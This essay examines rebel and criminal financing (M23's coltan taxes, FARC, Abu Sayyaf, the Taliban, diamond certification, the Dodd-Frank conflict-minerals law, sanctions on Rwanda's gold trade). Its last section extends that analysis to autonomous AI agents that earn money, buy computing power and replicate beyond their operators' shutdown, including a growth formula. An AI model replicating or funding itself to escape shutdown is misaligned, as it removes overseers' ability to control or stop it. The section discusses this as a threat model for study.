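M23 is a mostly Tutsi movement in eastern Congo. It grew out of the CNDP, which Laurent Nkunda led until Rwanda arrested him. M23 began its current rebellion in 2021 and captured the region's two main cities, Goma and Bukavu, in early 2025. UN experts say that Rwandan troops fight alongside it, but Rwanda denies supporting it directly.

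Taxes are the largest part of M23's income, according to a 2026 article by The New Humanitarian on allAfrica. The group charges trucks, motorbike taxis, shops, border traders and aid organisations, and collects fees for water, electricity and land titles. It has also held Rubaya, one of the world's main sources of coltan, since 2024. UN experts estimated in 2024 that its levies on coltan brought in about $800,000 a month. By late 2025 it controlled nearly half of South Kivu province's output of coltan and tin ore, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* on the DRC (2025).

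The coltan levies come to nearly $10 million a year, enough for about 3,200 fighters at $3,000 each. In September and October 2025, M23 announced that almost 17,000 new soldiers had finished training, but the UN experts could not confirm the figure. If it is roughly right, coltan alone can't support the army, and taxes, Rwandan help and unpaid labour have to cover the rest. The experts describe systematic forced recruitment and high rates of desertion, so a large income and a strong sponsor have not given M23 a loyal army.

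M23's need for taxes puts some limit on what it can take. One businessman told The New Humanitarian that M23's taxes had helped to close his drinks factory, which now pays no tax. But that need has not protected people whom M23 suspects of helping its enemies. UN and humanitarian sources reported that more than 300 civilians had died in one chiefdom, Bwito, during operations that began in April 2025. According to the UN experts, Rwandan units led those operations jointly with M23, so it is hard to blame the killings on a sponsor too far away to restrain the rebels.

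Rwanda also has some control over much of the money M23 earns for itself. Many of the minerals leave through Rwanda, and traders pay M23's per-kilogram coltan fees at a bank on the Rwandan side of the border. The Congolese government ordered banks in rebel areas to close, so most other trade now passes through Rwanda too. *Violence for Sale* (Behalal, 2026), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes coltan as Rwanda's "de facto reward" for its part in the war. If so, the mines help to pay Rwanda as well as M23, which makes delegation cheaper still and gives Rwanda a reason to continue.

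M23 has lost Rwandan support before. After it first captured Goma in November 2012, foreign donors suspended aid to Rwanda. A year later, the Congolese army and a UN brigade defeated M23 when little help came from Rwanda. M23 now has mines and millions of people to tax, so it might last longer without Rwandan troops than it did then. If Rwanda also closed the border to M23's minerals, the group would have to rely mainly on taxes from a region with no working banks, a closed airport and farmers who can't reach their fields.

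## Do rebels who traffic turn into criminals?

Rebels who lose a foreign sponsor often turn to crime, and some researchers think that crime can then change what they are fighting for. Makarenko (2004) made the best-known version of this argument in *The Crime-Terror Continuum*. She placed terrorist groups at one end of a line and organised criminals at the other, and argued that groups can move along it in either direction. In her view, the two kinds of group became harder to tell apart after the Cold War, as terrorists came to rely more on crime for revenue. Researchers in this field often write "terrorist" where others would write "rebel", and many of their examples, including FARC, fought civil wars.

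### From alliance to a change of purpose

A political group that moves towards crime may begin with an alliance, for instance by buying forged papers from criminals or guarding their laboratories. It may then adopt criminal methods and run the business itself, so that it no longer needs partners it can't trust. At the point Makarenko calls convergence, it pursues both profit and political aims. If it goes further, profit becomes its purpose, and it keeps its slogans only to recruit or frighten people.

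The table gives evidence that would place a group at each position, and other ways to explain the same evidence.

| Position | Evidence | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Leaders on both sides make repeated deals | Extortion, or members acting on their own |
| Criminal methods | Members traffic or kidnap on the leaders' orders | None needed, but this doesn't show why they do it |
| Convergence | The group takes risks for profit that don't help the war, and others for political aims that don't pay | Factions with different aims |
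| Change of purpose | For years, the group turns down political gains to protect its income | Distrust of the government's promises |

Behaviour alone rarely reveals a group's motive, because rebels need money to win and traffickers may need to fight for territory to make money. Both might tax poppy or attack an army post beside a smuggling route. Even what looks like an alliance may be extortion. Omelicheva and Markowitz (2021), in *Rethinking Intersections of Crime and Terrorism*, point out that al-Qaeda in the Islamic Maghreb may have protected Colombian cocaine traffickers for a fee or simply extorted money from them. Crime can also serve a military purpose, as when Boko Haram in Nigeria chose whom to rob partly for strategic reasons.

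Better evidence comes from choices between money and politics, such as whether a group gives up a profitable trade for seats in parliament. Makarenko's doctoral thesis, *The Crime-Terror Continuum* (2005), dates FARC's alliances with drug traffickers to 1982–1994, its own capacity for organised crime to 1994–1999 and the convergence of crime and terrorism within it to 1999–2003, and then discusses FARC as a criminal organisation. But in 2016 FARC's leaders gave up their cocaine income for a modest role in politics, and nearly all the members demobilised. That is hard to explain if profit had already replaced politics as the group's aim.

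Makarenko could reply that FARC had moved back along her crime-terror continuum, or that the army's attacks had made the drug trade less attractive, and either could be true. But because the continuum allows movement in both directions and doesn't specify when groups will move, it can fit almost any history after the fact and predicts very little. Her account fits the splinter groups that stayed in the coca areas better than it fits FARC itself.

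### Why would a group change?

One proposed cause is recruitment. A group's character can change without any member changing their mind, if opportunists replace those who die or leave. If a group loses a third of its members each year and replaces them with people who join for the money, about 56% of its members will be newcomers after two years. Omelicheva and Markowitz suggest that Islamic State diluted its ideology in this way by recruiting criminals in Europe.

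A founder's death may have a similar effect. Commanders may obey a founder because he taught or recruited them, but his successor may have to pay them to stay loyal or let them raise their own money.

War can also become profitable in itself. Cornell (2007) argues in *Narcotics and Armed Conflict* that the drug industry tends to strengthen insurgents and weaken the state, and that in some cases involvement in crime gives insurgents a reason to keep fighting. Peace might bring police, courts and legal competitors. Cornell (2005) had earlier complained in *The Interaction of Narcotics and Conflict* that researchers tended to lump drugs together with other lootable resources such as diamonds, with mixed results. The distinction matters here because a government can license a former rebel to mine diamonds but can't easily license him to export heroin.

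A drug-funded group may also fight on for reasons other than greed. Graham (2011), in *Decisive Victories or Negotiated Settlements*, argues that most governments can't let rebels keep an illegal income after a peace agreement, so neither side expects an agreement to last. She compares two Colombian guerrilla groups, the ELN and the Popular Liberation Army (EPL), which had similar aims, recruits, numbers and areas of operation. The army nearly destroyed both in the 1970s. The ELN recovered by extorting money from companies, bombing pipelines and kidnapping, and it is still fighting. The EPL didn't find a comparable income and made peace in 1991. On this account, the money affected whether the groups could settle but didn't necessarily change what they wanted. Two groups are too few to establish this, and the ELN may have been more committed from the start.

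The last proposed cause is isolation from supporters. A group that no longer gets food and donations from sympathisers may rob or kidnap to survive, which drives away more supporters. But not all crime isolates a group. Protecting farmers' poppy crops from eradication, for example, can win the farmers' support.

### Abu Sayyaf

Abdurajak Janjalani, an Islamic preacher, founded Abu Sayyaf in the southern Philippines around 1991 to fight for an Islamic state. After police killed him in December 1998, his brother Khadaffy succeeded him but had only loose control over factions on different islands. In April 2000 one faction seized 21 people at Sipadan, a Malaysian diving resort, and press reports put the ransoms at more than $10 million. The Philippine military's estimate of the group's strength rose above 1,000 around that time and then fell to a few hundred over the next few years. These estimates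 are rough, but they suggest that ransom money attracted many recruits who didn't stay once the army attacked.

Omelicheva and Markowitz report that studies of crime and terrorism often cite Abu Sayyaf as a group whose ideology had become secondary to profit. But in February 2004 its members bombed a passenger ferry, SuperFerry 14, and killed 116 people. Its leader, Khadaffy Janjalani, was also working more closely with Jemaah Islamiyah, an Indonesian group linked to al-Qaeda. These events may suggest a return to politics, but the ferry company had reportedly refused to pay Abu Sayyaf protection money. The bombing could have been terrorism, punishment for not paying, or both.

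Soldiers killed Khadaffy in 2006, and kidnapping again became the group's main activity. In 2014 another of its leaders, Isnilon Hapilon, pledged allegiance to Islamic State. Three years later his followers and allied militants seized much of the city of Marawi and held out against the army for five months, until he and most of the others were dead. They probably did not do this for money. Other Abu Sayyaf factions, however, went on kidnapping sailors and tourists in the Sulu islands. The group's movement towards crime and back therefore seems to have depended largely on which faction was most active, and it makes little sense to give the whole group one position on Makarenko's line.

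### The Taliban

Years of taxing opium did not stop the Taliban from pursuing political power. They taxed it when they first ruled Afghanistan in the 1990s, and again as insurgents after 2001. Some commanders got rich, but the movement also spent the money on more sophisticated attacks, and it took Kabul in 2021.

The Taliban have also banned poppy twice while in power, in 2000 and 2022. The first ban cut the national crop by about 90% within a year, although sceptics suspected them of trying to raise the price of opium already in storage. By the time of the second ban, they had customs revenue to replace some of the lost opium tax. So neither ban proves they were indifferent to drug money, but a group that existed mainly to make money from opium would be unlikely to ban the crop.

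The loss of leaders did not change the Taliban's aims either. Their founder, Mullah Omar, died in 2013, and an American drone killed his successor in 2016. One reason may be that the Taliban had a religious leadership with authority over the whole movement, which Abu Sayyaf lacked after Janjalani's death. The Taliban also had a realistic chance of taking power. Abu Sayyaf, with a few hundred men on small islands, had almost none, and it may be harder to keep fighting for a political aim that nobody expects to achieve.

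### Which groups enter the drug trade?

Statistical studies are better at showing which groups take up crime than why they do. In *When Terrorists Go Bad*, Asal, Milward and Schoon (2015) studied 395 terrorist organisations and found that connections to other terrorist groups were the most significant predictor of drug trafficking. Groups with an ethnic political cause were also more likely to traffic, while religious ideology had no significant effect. This counts against the idea that groups with strong beliefs stay out of the drug trade. Connections might help a group find suppliers and routes, but trafficking could also create the connections.

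Phillips and Schiele (2023), in *Dogs and Cats Living Together?*, studied which groups cooperated with criminal organisations in a similar sample of nearly 400. Older and more lethal groups were more likely to do so, as were those already in the drug trade or allied with other terrorists. They found some evidence that ethnic armed groups were less likely to cooperate with criminals, although Asal and colleagues had found them more likely to traffic. Both findings could be true if ethnic armed groups can rely on relatives and traders from their own community, often across a border, and so need outside criminals less.

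Phillips and Schiele also found some evidence that groups with state sponsors were more likely to work with criminals. That fits poorly with the idea that groups turn to crime because they have lost their sponsors, though a sponsor's smuggling contacts might explain the finding. They note that another study of 183 organisations found religious ideology was associated with crime, so the result for religion depends on the sample or on what counts as crime. None of these studies measured whether a group's aims changed after it entered the trade.

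### Who counts as a criminal?

Makarenko's critics object that her line puts different activities on one scale. Taxing a farmer's opium, as the Taliban did, is different from smuggling heroin across a border, and a group can do either without being a mafia. Makarenko later replaced the single line with two planes, one for the methods a group borrows and one for the merging of groups, and accepted that a group could have political and economic motives at once. This is an improvement, but researchers still have to work out what a group's motives are. Omelicheva and Markowitz add that the field often treats dealings between individual members as cooperation between whole organisations, and that critics accuse it of looking mainly for cases that confirm its theory.

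A government can also call rebels criminals to avoid discussing their demands or its own conduct. Kalyvas (2001), in *"New" and "Old" Civil Wars*, disputed the common view that civil wars after the Cold War were criminal while earlier ones had been political, and noted that this view had encouraged opposition to Sierra Leone's 1999 peace agreement. That agreement put the RUF's leader, Foday Sankoh, in charge of a commission overseeing the country's diamonds. The RUF supported its opponents' case by taking about 500 UN peacekeepers hostage the following May, but most of its fighters had disarmed by early 2002, after British and UN forces increased pressure on them. The United States also signed an agreement with the Taliban in 2020, after American officials had spent years describing them as drug traffickers.

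In *How Civil Wars Help Explain Organized Crime*, Kalyvas (2015) rejects both calling Mexico's drug violence a civil war and calling civil wars a form of crime. He thinks researchers can still usefully compare how civil wars and organised crime begin and end, how the groups organise and fight, and how they govern territory. The two differ mainly in political purpose, since rebels want to rule a state or break away from one.

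Lessing (2015) argues in *Logics of Violence in Criminal War* that cartels fight each other for territory, much as rebels fight states, but fight the state only to influence what it does, for instance to make it stop arresting them. Decisive victory over the state is therefore impossible or undesirable for a cartel, Lessing argues. A cartel gets what it wanted if the police agree to ignore its trafficking, but a rebel group that accepts the same offer gives up its original aim, at least for a time.

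### Does a turn to crime make a group grow?

A leader who wants to get rich has less reason to build a large army than one who wants to seize the capital. In an invented example, each fighter costs $3,000 a year, and more fighters can guard more of a smuggling trade, up to a point.

| Fighters | Income ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Left over ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
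| 1,000 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| 3,500 | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 |

A leader who cares only about profit does best with about 1,000 fighters, while one who spends everything on the war can support 3,500 from the same trade. If the first leader can then bribe the army with $1 million to leave the smuggling routes alone, he might need only 500 fighters to keep his income of $9 million. He could dismiss half his men and clear $6.5 million.

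Bryce Reeder and co-authors propose a similar pattern in *Rebel Resource Efficiency and the Escalation of Civil Conflict*, according to a summary by The World. Rebels with few resources are vulnerable and avoid battle. A steady income emboldens them to attack, but if it becomes large enough, they prefer enjoying it to fighting. The Taliban's attacks increased after good opium seasons, and African rebel groups fought more after capturing mines, so those groups seem to have been at the emboldened stage. Less fighting by a very rich group wouldn't prove that it had lost interest in politics, because the government might be afraid to attack it.

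Profit-seeking groups sometimes fight the state. Mexico's drug war involved more than 16,000 killings and about 600 attacks on soldiers in 2011, several years after the government began a military campaign against the cartels. In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, security forces occupied a major gang stronghold in November 2010 without the bloodbath many had predicted, and the gangs then seemed to move away from confrontation. Whether criminals fight the state probably depends on what they expect to gain from fighting or hiding.

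Drug profits can also split armed groups. Colombia's main paramilitary federation, the AUC, broke into rival criminal bands as its leaders fought over local drug income, according to research by Cornell and Michael Jonsson cited by E-International Relations.

A group can grow while at peace with the state. The United Wa State Army, on Burma's border with China, accepted a ceasefire in 1989 that left it free to profit from opium and later, by most outside accounts, from methamphetamine. It has hardly fought the Burmese army since, yet it has become the country's largest ethnic armed group, with an estimated 20,000–30,000 fighters. It governs its own territory and wants the government to recognise its autonomy, so its leaders may need a large army to protect their political position as well as their business.

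## Can an armed group be cut off from its money?

Governments that can neither defeat an armed group nor reach a deal with it often try to cut off its income. They can destroy drug crops or refuse to pay ransoms, but most other measures target goods on their way from where they are produced to the final buyer.

| Point on the route | Measure | How rebels or traders can get round it |
|---|---|---|
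| Mine, oil well or laboratory | Air strikes, raids, mining bans | Rebuild, or move to another site |
| Road, border or airstrip | Checkpoints, patrols, blockades | Bribe officials, or take another route |
| Export office | Certificates of origin | Smuggle the goods to a country that will certify them |
| Smelter and manufacturer | Checks on suppliers, known as due diligence | Sell to buyers who don't check |
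| Trader, refinery or bank | Sanctions | Use a new company, another currency or cash |

Fewer people usually handle a resource at each later stage of its supply chain. Hundreds of thousands of people may dig a mineral, but only a few smelters can process it, so the smelters are easier to monitor. Pressure on a smelter is less precise, however, because it can hurt miners who never paid a rebel.

### Certificates for diamonds

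The best-known certificate scheme is the Kimberley Process, which governments, diamond companies and campaigners began negotiating in Kimberley, South Africa, in 2000. It started work in January 2003. Each member government must control its rough diamonds from the mine to the export office, where officials seal every parcel in a tamper-resistant container and issue a numbered certificate stating the parcel's weight, value and origin. Importing countries must refuse parcels without a certificate, and members may not trade rough diamonds with non-members.

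Members of the Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, also publish production and trade figures, which can expose smuggling. In 2004 the scheme expelled Congo-Brazzaville because it was exporting far more diamonds than it could plausibly mine. But controls are weak between the mine and the first licensed dealer. A smuggler can carry a stone across a border to a dealer who registers it as local. Once officials have sealed it in a parcel with other stones, it is very hard to tell where it came from.

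The Kimberley Process defines conflict diamonds as rough diamonds that rebel movements or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Government soldiers can therefore kill miners and sell the stones without the stones counting as conflict diamonds. Zimbabwe's army killed about 200 people when it took over the Marange diamond fields in 2008, according to Human Rights Watch, and the Kimberley Process let exports resume three years later.

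The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone were over before the Kimberley Process began, so it can't have ended them. The UN's earlier embargoes are more plausible causes. In 1998 the Security Council banned Angolan diamonds that lacked a government certificate, and in 2000 it banned diamonds from Sierra Leone until the government had a certificate system. But UNITA had handed back the Cuango valley, its richest diamond area, around the start of 1998, and it lost its headquarters towns the following year. In Sierra Leone, British troops arrived two months before the embargo, and Guinea's army badly damaged the RUF within a few months of the embargo.

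Sierra Leone's official diamond exports rose from about $10 million in 2000 to more than $125 million in 2004. Certificates may have helped, but the government also regained the diamond fields in those years, so exports would probably have risen anyway.

The price that rebels received would be better evidence. If the embargo made UNITA sell $300 million of diamonds a year at a 20% discount, UNITA lost $60 million a year, enough for 20,000 fighters at the $3,000 each assumed earlier. That would be a serious loss, though rebels lose all the income from a diamond field when an army captures it.

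The Kimberley Process suspended diamond exports from the Central African Republic in May 2013, after rebels seized the capital. By late 2014, UN experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats worth $24 million. The suspension probably lowered the price armed groups could get, but it did not stop them from selling. It also closed the legal market to miners in peaceful areas.

### Bombing oil and heroin

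Oil is easier to attack than diamonds because wells don't move and tanker trucks are visible from the air. Islamic State controlled oil fields in Syria and Iraq from 2014 and sold much of the crude at the wellhead to independent traders, who brought their own trucks. The United States and its allies bombed small refineries in 2014 and began a larger campaign against the oil trade in October 2015. In one attack that November, American aircraft destroyed 116 trucks after dropping leaflets that warned drivers to run.

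American officials claimed in 2016 that the strikes had cut Islamic State's oil revenue by as much as half. Quy-Toan Do and co-authors independently estimated production from satellite measurements of the heat from gas burning at the wells. They found that output averaged about 56,000 barrels a day in late 2014, 35,000 in 2015 and 16,000 in 2016.

The satellite estimates support the claim that oil output fell sharply, but the bombing did not cause all of the fall. Output had already dropped by more than a third before most of the larger campaign took place. Islamic State was also losing oil fields to ground forces, and world oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2016. Researchers at King's College London estimated that the group's total income fell from as much as $1.9 billion in 2014 to at most $870 million in 2016. They thought the main reason was lost territory,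 whose residents the group could no longer tax.

Islamic State adapted to the air strikes on its oil trade. Refining moved to makeshift backyard stills, and drivers stopped forming long queues at the wells. The group also continued to tax shops, farms and salaries, and bombing could not stop this without hitting the people being taxed. The strikes seem to have worked best as part of a campaign that also took away the group's other income.

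American forces tried something similar against Afghan heroin laboratories, starting in November 2017. After about three weeks, they claimed to have destroyed 25 laboratories and $80 million of drug money, costing the Taliban $16 million. The $16 million estimate assumes the Taliban would have received 20% of the value. At 5%, the strikes would have cost them $4 million, and even less if the laboratories held fewer drugs than officials thought.

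David Mansfield, who has studied the Afghan drug trade for decades, used satellite images and interviews to check these claims. He concluded that officials had overstated both the value of the drugs and the Taliban's share. A laboratory needs little more than barrels, stoves, presses and chemicals, so its owner can replace it cheaply within days. The Taliban could also tax opium at the farm or on the road, no matter which laboratory processed it.

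By early 2019, American forces had hit about 200 drug targets and estimated that the Taliban had lost roughly $40 million, but they still had no independent measure of what the group had received. That May, strikes on suspected drug laboratories in Farah and Nimroz provinces killed at least 30 civilians, according to the UN mission in Afghanistan. The United States disputed this, partly because it regarded people working in the laboratories as legitimate targets.

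### The American conflict-minerals law

In July 2010 the US Congress tried to cut armed groups in eastern Congo off from their mineral income by regulating the companies that bought the minerals. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banking, requires companies listed in the United States to investigate and report whether their products contain tin, tantalum (refined from coltan), tungsten or gold from Congo or its neighbours. It does not forbid them to buy these minerals.

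Many companies found it easier to stop buying from the region than to trace each shipment. Congo supplied about 15% of the world's coltan and a much smaller share of the other minerals, so most companies could buy elsewhere. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there. Congo's president, Joseph Kabila, also banned artisanal mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011. Gold miners were much less affected because smugglers could still carry gold across the border.

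Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, found that the law led to more looting of civilians and moved battles towards gold-mining areas. They compare the armed groups at the mines to Olson's stationary bandits, who have less reason to protect people once they can no longer collect money from them. Before the law, armed men at some mines charged each miner 500 Congolese francs on Thursdays and Fridays, according to an earlier draft of the paper (Parker and Vadheim 2014).

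An invented example shows the choice facing a group at a tin mine.

| Option | Yearly gain before the boycott | Yearly gain after it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and tax the tin mine | 100 | 30 |
| Loot nearby villages | 50 | 50 |
| Fight for a gold mine and tax it | 70 | 70 |

Before the boycott, the group stays at the tin mine. Afterwards, it fights for a gold mine if it is strong enough and loots if it isn't. Its income falls by 30 or 50, so the boycott takes money from the group but also causes more violence. Advocates of the law claimed it had helped cut armed groups' profits from tin, tantalum and tungsten by 65%. Even if that is right, lower profits don't show that civilians were safer.

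Parker and Vadheim used the locations of 659 mining sites to compare areas of eastern Congo that the policies targeted with other areas there, from 2004 to 2012. They estimated that the law raised the probability of looting by at least 143%. But surveyors had mapped mainly the mines that were easiest to reach, and the boycott may have hurt those mines most.

Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, repeated Parker and Vadheim's analysis with 2,282 sites and three more years of data. They compared 27 affected territories with 43 others, before and after July 2010. Using the original sites and years, they found that looting became 127% more likely in the average affected territory. With all the sites, the increase was 89%, and with data up to 2015 it was no longer statistically significant. The increase in looting may therefore have been largely temporary.

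The increase in violence around gold lasted longer. Over the full period, each additional ten gold mines in an affected territory raised the chance of a battle in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 12.7% before the law. Stoop and colleagues report that in territories with the average number of gold mines (46.8), battles became 44% more likely, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. They multiplied the effect of one mine by 46.8 to get these figures, which therefore measure the additional increase compared with an affected territory with no gold, not the law's whole effect.

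If violence spread from affected territories to the others, comparing the two would understate the harm. Bloem (2023), in *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, therefore compared Congo with countries elsewhere in Africa and found a larger increase. Earlier slides with the same title (Bloem 2019) give preliminary figures from 39 countries for 2004 to 2016. The chance of any conflict in a Congolese district in a given month roughly doubled, rising 14.3 percentage points from 14.0%. There was no overall effect across Congo and the neighbouring countries that the law also covers.

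This avoids one problem but creates another, because the law's estimated effect now includes the effects of anything else that changed only in Congo after 2010. Congo had a disputed election in 2011, and the first M23 rebellion began in 2012. The estimate for riots and protests, which rose even faster than battles, could easily include unrest over the election.

Bloem's slides also report that the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by about half relative to other mines. Losing this work lowers the opportunity cost of fighting, and Bloem thinks this effect may outweigh the armed groups' losses. Parker and Vadheim doubted that lost wages could explain why attacks on civilians rose more than battles, or why the battles moved to gold areas. Both mechanisms may have operated, since the boycott deprived miners of wages and armed groups of taxes.

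### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the law argue that its benefits take longer to appear. Looting can't replace a steady mining income forever, so armed groups should eventually run short of weapons and fighters, and the state could then take over the areas they leave. Stoop and colleagues answer that the Congolese state may be no gentler than the rebels. During Kabila's ban, control of some mines passed to soldiers and politicians closer to him.

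The ban's effects are also hard to separate from those of the American law, because the ban covered 22 of the 27 territories that Stoop and colleagues count as affected by the law. In 2011 the Congolese army also withdrew many units from the Kivu provinces for reorganisation, and militias moved into the areas the units had left. This could have increased violence in the affected territories even without a boycott, though it doesn't obviously explain why the increase was concentrated around gold.

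Some evidence suggests that the law got armed groups out of certain mines. Bloem estimates that their presence at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 27 to 31 percentage points relative to other mines, from a starting level of 33%. Bloem calls this weak evidence because the estimate, though large, is uncertain. Part of the relative fall may also reflect armed groups arriving at gold mines rather than leaving tin, tantalum and tungsten mines.

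The defenders' best statistical support is a 2024 study by Bok Baik and co-authors, which found that violence fell in areas with tin, tantalum and tungsten mines but rose in gold areas. Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues object in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (2026) that the study treated 2014, when companies first had to file reports, as the start of the policy. The study's data began in 2010, so nearly all of its "before" period came after the boycott had started. If violence rose in 2011 and later returned to normal, the return would look like an improvement.

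Rockmore and colleagues extended the analysis to 2022 and kept the years before the law. In affected areas with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event rose by 69% and the chance of a battle by 102%. They found no measurable effect overall around mines for the other three minerals. They write that violence became more likely in the areas with the fewest and the most of those mines, but their results table gives negative coefficients for both groups. If the table is right, the law may have done less harm in those areas than they suggest, or even some good.

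The studies agree most about gold, the most portable mineral, which the boycott left almost untouched. That makes the boycott hard to defend, but the studies give less support to the view that checking suppliers always backfires. Checks might do less harm if honest miners could prove where their ore came from before buyers left. That is still difficult. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 62% of the companies that investigated their suppliers in 2023 could not determine where their minerals came from.

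### European rules

The European Union's conflict-minerals regulation has applied since January 2021 and covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. It requires importers of ores and metals to check their suppliers in conflict areas anywhere in the world, so Congo's miners are less likely to face a boycott aimed at them alone. But it doesn't cover finished goods, such as phones, and it exempts companies that import less than 100 kilograms of gold a year.

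A broader EU law will require the largest companies to look for human rights abuses throughout their supply chains. A revision agreed in December 2025 limits it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and delays compliance until July 2029. Neither law can do much about gold sold outside Europe, and Dubai has long been the main market for the region's gold.

### Sanctions on Rwanda's gold trade

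Smugglers can hide gold from border guards, but anyone selling large amounts usually needs a refinery to turn it into bars and a bank to receive the payment. In June 2026 the United States sanctioned Gasabo Gold Refinery in Kigali, Rwanda, along with its chairman, its general manager and three mining companies, according to Legit.ng's *US Sanctions Rwandan Gold Refinery Over Congo Smuggling Allegations* (2026). The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Rwandan Gold Refinery and Network Enabling Illicit Conflict Minerals Trade* accuses them of working with M23 to smuggle minerals out of Congo.

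The Treasury estimated that at least 60 kilograms of gold were smuggled to Gasabo in early 2026. At about $5,000 an ounce, 60 kilograms is worth nearly $10 million, and M23 would have received only part of that. Rwanda exported 19.4 tons of gold in 2024 despite mining very little, according to Miningmx's *US sanctions Rwanda refinery over Congo gold*, so 60 kilograms is about 0.3% of a year's exports. Either most of Rwanda's gold comes from other sources or the Treasury has traced only a small part of the trade.

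Rwandan officials called the sanctions unfair and accused Congo of working with a hostile Hutu militia, Katusiime reports in *US-DRC alliance piles pressure on Rwanda*. The EU had already sanctioned the Gasabo refinery in 2025, yet the smuggling the Treasury describes took place the following year. European sanctions alone evidently did not stop it, perhaps because the refinery could sell elsewhere.

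American sanctions are harder to avoid because international gold traders mostly use dollars. On 28 October the United States also sanctioned Rwanda's defence ministry and Zigama, a savings society that serves the security forces. The Treasury says a Zigama branch helped transport gold from rebel territory, according to Reuters' *US imposes sanctions on Rwanda's defense ministry over Congo conflict*. It also says Zigama handled tens of millions of dollars in transactions for M23. Human Rights Watch's *New US Sanctions Target Rwanda's Abusive Role in Eastern Congo* (2026) explains that the sanctions effectively bar both institutions from using dollars internationally. Foreign banks risk penalties if they help either institution, according to The Rio Times' *US Sanctions Rwanda's Defence Ministry* (2026).

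It is too early to know whether the sanctions will weaken M23. They could matter more by putting pressure on Rwanda than by disrupting the gold trade, since M23 lost in 2013 after donors had suspended aid to Rwanda. But Rwanda now earns money from Congo's minerals, which it could lose if it withdraws.

### How to judge a new measure

A measure is more likely to work if the goods have to pass through a few places that a government can control, if the group can't easily replace the income, and if few other people lose their work. The table gives rough judgments of how well the cases above meet these conditions.

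| Income | Chokepoints | How easily the group can switch | Who else loses work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State's oil | Large fields and visible trucks | With difficulty once it was losing cities | Drivers and refiners |
| Afghan heroin laboratories | Many, and cheap to rebuild | Easily, by taxing opium elsewhere | Laboratory workers |
| Alluvial diamonds | Few export offices, but long borders | Depends on the group's other income | Diggers and small traders |
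| Congo's tin, tantalum and tungsten | Few smelters | Easily where there is gold or someone to loot | Very many miners |
| Congolese gold sold through Rwanda | Few refineries and banks, many smugglers | Fairly easily for M23, which taxes millions of people | Miners, if honest buyers leave too |

Congo's tin trade shows that controlling a chokepoint may not be enough to cut off an armed group's money. A few smelters could close most of the legal market, but the armed groups had other sources of income, which the miners often lacked. Some groups also turned to charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, according to UN reports that Stoop and colleagues cite.

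The loss to a group is easy to overstate if we count only the money that a measure stops:

net loss = income from the source × share stopped − new income from elsewhere

If sanctions stopped half of M23's $800,000 a month in coltan levies, the group would lose $4.8 million a year, enough to support 1,600 fighters at $3,000 each. If it then raised $3.6 million more a year from truck drivers and shopkeepers outside the coltan trade, they would cover three-quarters of that loss, and the group would be short only $1.2 million, enough to support 400 fighters.

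## Would money earned by autonomous AI agents work as loot does for rebels?

A rebel group can support only as many fighters as it can pay for, and a similar limit applies to AI agents. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, for instance by writing code, sending emails or buying services online. It needs computing power to run, and a person or company nearly always pays for that. In 2024, METR, an American research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which agents that nobody controls earn money, buy computing power with it and run more copies of themselves.

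*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at four levels of independence. At the first, a sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it by closing the program. At the second, the agent earns at least as much as it costs, but whoever runs its server can still shut it down. At the third, it starts copies on other servers, and at the fourth, it also changes its own methods when markets or platforms change. Qu and colleagues accept that no agent has reached the fourth level, but they think one could soon.

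The agents in this account pursue whatever goal a developer gave them, so they don't have to rebel. The developer may have released them as an experiment or lost interest in them. Like the feasibility hypothesis, the scenario is about whether actors can fund themselves, whatever their aims.

### When would the copies multiply?

Qu and colleagues state two conditions. An agent's expected revenue must cover its running costs, which include failed attempts, and new copies must start faster than others are shut down. If profit is the only money available for new copies, the two conditions combine into one:

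(e − c) ÷ k > s

Here e is what a copy earns in a day, c is what it costs to run for a day, k is the cost of starting a new copy, and s is the share of copies that somebody shuts down each day. The figures in the table are invented.

| | High earnings | After competition cuts earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Daily earnings per copy (e) | $60 | $50 |
| Daily running cost (c) | $48 | $48 |
| Cost of a new copy (k) | $200 | $200 |
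| Daily growth before shutdowns | 6% | 1% |
| Daily growth if 2% are shut down each day | 4% | −1% |
| 100 copies become, after 30 days | about 324 | about 74 |

Cutting earnings by a sixth removes five-sixths of the growth, because the copies earn only slightly more than they cost to run. If 2% of the copies are shut down each day, each copy has to earn $52 a day to keep the population steady. The copies might also compete with each other. If every additional 1,000 copies lowered each copy's daily earnings by $1, a population whose copies each earned $60 a day at first would stop growing at about 8,000.

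A single agent would be fragile even at the higher earnings. It would need 17 days to save $200 and would have about a 71% chance of lasting that long.

Still, the formula allows a kind of growth that a diamond field doesn't, because each new copy of an agent brings in earnings that can pay for further copies, whereas a new fighter doesn't add to the supply of diamonds. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but it is the main reason to think that earnings might matter even more to agents than loot does to rebels.

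### What have agents earned so far?

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock and set the prices, but people at a partner firm, Andon Labs, handled the inventory, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Anthropic concluded that the model made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. In a second phase, with newer models and better software, the business expanded to New York and London and had few loss-making weeks, Anthropic reports. It still made legal errors, and customers could still manipulate it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. The shop also had premises and customers, which an agent on its own would have to find.

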